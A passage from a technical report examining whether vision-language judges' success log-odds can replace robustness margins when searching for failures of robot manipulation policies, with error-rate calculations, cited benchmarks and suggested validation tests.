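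### Success, progress and distance from failure

A high score from a judge could mean that the robot probably succeeded, that it had nearly finished the task, or that it stayed far from failing. The mug rollouts show how these three quantities can differ.

Chen states that RoboJev's output is the probability that the robot had completed the task by the end of the episode, not a measure of progress. Rollouts A, B and C all succeeded, so a judge that saw everything clearly would give each a probability of 1. Any differences between their scores would come from the judge's uncertainty. C might score lower than A because the mug is nearer the edge, or because the arm blocked the camera's view. The probability also isn't one minus the policy's failure rate, since a policy that fails a tenth of the time can still produce a clear success.

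A progress score also reaches its maximum at success, so it doesn't measure how narrowly the robot succeeded. Robometer labels the last frame of every expert demonstration 1, whether the robot placed the object neatly or only just managed it. Earlier in the task, a robot carrying the mug tilted at 29 degrees has made as much progress as one carrying it at 10 degrees. TOPReward mixes success and progress, because it asks the judge about success but treats the rise in the answer's probability as progress.

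The robustness margin measures distance from failure, and none of these judges learned that distance from labelled examples. In the closest test, Liang and colleagues checked whether the final scores put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at a task in the right order. But in their example of a suboptimal attempt, the robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it, so the ranking reflects how far the robot got through the task rather than how well it stayed clear of a limit.

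A high ROC-AUC also doesn't show that a judge's scores give more information than pass/fail, because it doesn't measure differences among successes or among failures. A judge that gave 0.9 to every success and 0.1 to every failure would have a perfect ROC-AUC of 1, but its scores would have the same plateaus as a pass/fail signal.

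## Whether a judge's log-probability can replace a robustness margin

The proposal is to give each rollout's video to a vision-language judge, compute the log-odds of success, and have the optimizer minimize them as if they were a robustness margin. A judge score used this way is called surrogate robustness. Positive log-odds would mean a pass, negative log-odds a failure, and a falling score would mean that the search was approaching a failure. The log-probability of success can't serve as the margin directly, because it is never above zero and a margin has to be positive for a pass.

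In the mug example, the invented log-odds (8, 6, 4 and −4) would guide a search even better than the margins (4, 4, 1 and −1), because they distinguish A from B, which have the same margin. A real judge would be this useful only if five assumptions hold.

### A negative score means a real failure

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. If a policy fails in 2% of rollouts and the judge has the error rates of GPT-5 in *OSCAR*, the judge flags 351 of 1,000 rollouts. Only 18 of them, about 5%, are real failures.

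This calculation is illustrative because the error rates come from GPT-5's written answers on 100 clips of real robots, but other judges aren't much more accurate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 77%. The table repeats the calculation for that model and for RoboJev, assuming each is equally accurate on successes and failures.

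| Judge and test | Failures flagged | Successes wrongly flagged | Real failures among flagged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, *OSCAR* clips | 90% | 34% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *FailBench* | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| RoboJev, new labs and robots | 78% | 22% | 7% |
| RoboJev, robot in its training data | 95% | 5% | 29% |

A judge that catches 90% of failures must wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of successes for at least half of the rollouts it flags to be real failures.

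Judges also err in different directions. Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, the opposite of GPT-5's bias. The judge in *RoboWorld* (2026), a paper on learned simulators, was also too generous, with an average score about one point higher than the human average over about 100 rollouts. Judges with this bias miss real failures rather than report false ones.

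A constant bias wouldn't change the ranking, so the score could still guide a search. False alarms also make up a smaller share of the judge's flags as the search gets closer to a failure. If half of the rollouts failed, 73% of GPT-5's flags would be correct. But this assumes that the judge's errors are random. If they cluster in scenes where the arm blocks the camera, the search will move toward those scenes.

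### A lower passing score means a closer call

Before the first failure, the optimizer has only passing rollouts to compare, so surrogate robustness is most useful if it ranks those correctly. The published tests don't measure this. Chen and colleagues evaluated TOPReward using rank correlation with time, which compares moments within one successful rollout, and ROC-AUC compares successes with failures.

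A judge's score could have a perfect correlation with time and a perfect ROC-AUC and still mislead the search. Suppose the judge gave log-odds of 4, 6 and 8 to A, B and C and −4 to D, and its score rose steadily during each successful video. Both measures would be 1, but an optimizer minimizing the score would rank conditions like A's, which are the safest, ahead of conditions like C's.

There is still a reason to expect some relationship. Suppose a judge's estimate of the distance part of the margin is *y* cm, with a random error that has a logistic distribution (a bell shape similar to the normal) of scale *s* cm. If the judge starts with no preference for any distance and its probability correctly reflects the error, the probability of success is

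*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*y*/*s*))

and the log-odds are simply *y*/*s*. The judge's log-odds would then be proportional to the margin, apart from the error in *y*.

But *s* changes from scene to scene. In good light, with *s* = 0.5 cm, A's distance margin of 4 cm gives log-odds of about 8, and C's margin of 1 cm gives about 2. In a dim room, with *s* = 2 cm, A's log-odds also fall to about 2. The optimizer can't distinguish a narrow pass in good light from a comfortable pass in poor light, and dimming the room may be an easier way to lower the score than reducing the margin. The argument also covers only what the video shows, and a weakening grip may not be visible until the mug slips.

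Training results provide the best indirect evidence that small differences in the score are informative. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations, giving more weight to the steps at which TOPReward's score rose. Across six tasks on a real robot, the policy scored a total of 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary training on the same data. The weighting again used score differences between moments in one rollout, so the result doesn't show that the score can rank separate passing rollouts.

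### The score keeps changing when the judge is sure

Log-odds have no upper limit, unlike log-probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee useful differences between passing rollouts. RoboJev's training mostly rewards it for giving all successes the same answer, whether comfortable or narrow. Other models labeled about a fifth of its training episodes, and Chen kept an episode labeled this way only if the models' average probability of success was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. This made the labels more reliable but removed attempts that looked ambiguous, which may have included many near misses.

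Even if the judge rates every passing rollout as equally good, the log-odds will still differ slightly because of shadows, textures or rounding. This can be worse than an ordinary plateau because the optimizer cannot detect the tie. An engineer can measure how much the score varies when the robot's behaviour stays the same, and treat smaller differences as ties.

### Wording and camera noise stays small

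Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured one source of this variation. They scored 2,390 recordings of real robots, each under several instructions with the same meaning, 21,673 in total. The models gave written scores from 1 to 5. A recording counted as contradictory if one wording produced a 1 or 2 and another produced a 4 or 5.

| Model | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
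|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 3% | 7% | 9% |

Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably help, but RoboReward's low rates suggest that training on robot attempts did. Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average errors, those with fewer contradictions picked attempts that had made more progress.

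A search can use one fixed wording, which removes the variation between wordings but not the error. Another wording might have ranked the same rollouts differently, and scoring them again with the same wording won't reveal this. Averaging over several wordings works better. Suppose each wording shifts each rollout's log-odds by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the true log-odds of two rollouts differ by 2. One wording ranks them correctly 83% of the time, and the average of eight does so more than 99% of the time. At RoboJev's speed, eight judgements take about two seconds, much less than the rollout itself. But averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share.

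Averaging also explains why a weak judge can be good enough for comparing policies. In *OSCAR*, GPT-5 judged 65 generated videos for each of seven policies, and the resulting success rates had a 0.85 correlation with the real robots' success rates. An optimizer has to act on far fewer scores per scene, so averaging helps it less.

Camera noise is harder to average out if the search controls the camera and lighting, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. If a judge scored those rollouts, a scene could score badly because the judge couldn't see the outcome. To avoid this, a simulator can record the movement of every object, then replay the rollout for the judge with a fixed camera and good lighting. The policy still has to work in the original, difficult scene.

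### The judge still works in unusual scenes

An optimizer searches for conditions outside the ordinary range, where a judge has usually been tested less. RoboJev, for example, was less accurate and less well calibrated on new labs and robots.

In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on simulated and real sources, so simulated images aren't necessarily the problem. Accuracy depended more on the kind of evidence needed. The models did well when the outcome was clear from how an object had moved, but on assembly tasks that depended on contact, none had a balanced accuracy above 60%, where guessing gives 50%. More reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the images to the part that decided the outcome improved the best model by about two percentage points. Learned simulators can also introduce errors into the scene itself. In *RoboWorld*, objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape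 after the robot touched them, and the judge's scoring guide had a separate score for such rollouts.

Selection adds to these errors. Suppose 1,000 rollouts all pass, and their log-odds have a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Random error alone then gives a 74% chance that at least one has negative log-odds. An optimizer makes this more likely by returning to any region where the errors are large and negative. Chen warns that a controller trained on RoboJev's score could exploit the score's errors in a similar way, but hasn't yet measured the effect of such training.

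An engineer usually addresses this by labeling some of the lowest-scoring rollouts after each round. If most are false alarms from one kind of scene, the engineer can exclude that kind of scene or change the view given to the judge before continuing.

### What each score guarantees

The sign of a nonzero robustness margin provably shows whether a rollout satisfies the rule as written. The accuracy of a judge's sign is known only from testing, and the result applies to rollouts like those tested. If a judge wrongly flagged none of 299 randomly chosen successes, its false-alarm rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But that bound wouldn't cover the next batch of scenes, because the optimizer is designed to change which scenes it samples.

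The theorem doesn't help if the rule leaves out what people care about, or if nobody can write a rule. TOPReward's benchmark includes tasks such as setting a table and folding a towel. A judge can score these from a video and an instruction, whereas a margin would need an agreed way to measure how well a table is set.

For more ordinary tasks, writing the conditions may be easier than validating a judge. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) uses conditions that track a robot's progress through grasping, moving and placing an object. Each new task took about 35 lines of code and two hours of work. Where the simulator already reports the relevant positions and contacts, needing so little work is a strong reason to try a margin first.

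### Combining a judge with other checks

The simplest combination uses the judge to guide the search and a reliable success checker to decide which rollouts failed. If the benchmark has such a checker, the signal can be the judge's log-odds for rollouts that pass and a fixed number below all possible log-odds for rollouts that fail. Real failures then always rank first, and the judge only affects the order of the passes. A bad judge can waste rollouts but can't add false failures to the results.

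Without such a checker, a person has to watch the videos. At 30 seconds each, the 351 flagged rollouts in the GPT-5 example would take about three hours to review, so it makes sense to start with the lowest scores. The reviewer should also watch a random sample of the unflagged rollouts, because otherwise nobody will discover the failures that the judge passed.

The judge could also be used as an atom in an STL rule, though this is so far only a proposal. The rule might require the tilt always to stay below 30 degrees and the shelf to look tidy at the end. The simulator measures the tilt, and "log-odds above 0" represents tidiness. If the invented log-odds were for tidiness, the combined margins would be min(20, 8) = 8 for A, min(6, 6) = 6 for B, min(6, 4) = 4 for C and min(3, −4) = −4 for D.

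The usual soundness result still holds for the rule that the judge's log-odds must be positive, but positive log-odds don't guarantee that the shelf is tidy. There is also no natural way to convert log-odds to degrees. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 0.1 changes the margins to 20, 6, 6 and −40, so B and C now tie. A method that works on one part of the rule at a time, such as QB-robustness, avoids comparing log-odds with degrees.

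The judge's probabilities can also replace pass/fail results in the Gaussian-process method of Moss and colleagues. Within the predicted failure region, the method then samples more often from conditions with a higher predicted probability of failure, so a judge that is confident but wrong about a failure would lead to more rollouts under those conditions than a hesitant judge would.

The engineer should therefore correct the probabilities for the judge's error rates first. GPT-5 flags 90% of failures and 34% of successes, so a flag multiplies the odds of failure by 0.90/0.34, or about 2.6. For a policy that fails 2% of the time, a flag raises the probability of failure to only 5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.3%. Entering 0.99 and 0.01 instead would greatly overstate the evidence. This kind of Gaussian process averages nearby scores, so even with the corrected values, ten flags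 in similar scenes still give a predicted failure probability of about 5%. Adding trusted checks of a few of those scenes, with a lower noise variance, would let the model locate the failures.

### A test to run before the search

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no comparison of pass/fail, margin and judge scores on the same falsification task. An engineer can still test the main assumption with a small experiment on a simulated task that has both a judge and a trusted margin. The engineer would run a few hundred rollouts across the search range, keep only those that pass, and compute the rank correlation between the judge's log-odds and the margin.

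Leaving out the failures is essential. If half of the rollouts fail, a judge that separates passes from failures perfectly but orders each group at random will have a rank correlation with the margin of 0.75 over the whole set and about zero among the passes alone. With 100 passing rollouts, the standard error is about 0.1 when there is no relationship, so a correlation of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

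A judge whose score has a correlation of only 0.3 with the margin could still be useful. In the earlier cross-entropy example with a fixed spread, the margin moved the mean by 1.75 in the first update, so this judge would move it by about 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.53. If the correlation stayed the same, the search would usually find a failure within five batches, or 500 rollouts. The margin needed about 200, and random sampling needed 10,000 on average. The judge can be an imprecise substitute for the margin, but its errors must not consistently pull the search in another direction.

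The engineer should therefore also check whether the log-odds vary with brightness or camera angle among rollouts with similar margins. If they do, the search will probably exploit that relationship. The engineer should look especially closely at the ten lowest-scoring passes, because the optimizer would steer toward similar rollouts.

A good result for the mug doesn't prove that the judge can rank attempts at tidying a table, which has no margin to compare with. Simulator resets offer a substitute for the margin. Chen, Cao and Shou restarted failed rollouts from intermediate states, 16 to 32 times per state, to estimate the policy's remaining chance of success, and marked where it fell below 50%. They found that a sensible-looking signal can be a poor guide to where a rollout goes wrong. In 192 failed rollouts, a score based on distance to the goal identified the correct stage of the task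 only 46% of the time, while always naming the most common stage would have been right 52% of the time. The team's hand-written progress conditions were right 78% of the time.

They didn't test a vision-language judge or passing rollouts, but an engineer could use the same method for both. A pass whose chance of success once dropped to 60% came closer to failing than one whose chance never dropped below 95%, so the lowest chance during the rollout can stand in for the missing margin. Testing ten states with 20 restarts each takes 200 partial rollouts for every pass, and a reliable person or automated check still has to decide which restarts succeeded. That is far too much work to do inside a search, but it may be practical for a few dozen passes before the search begins.
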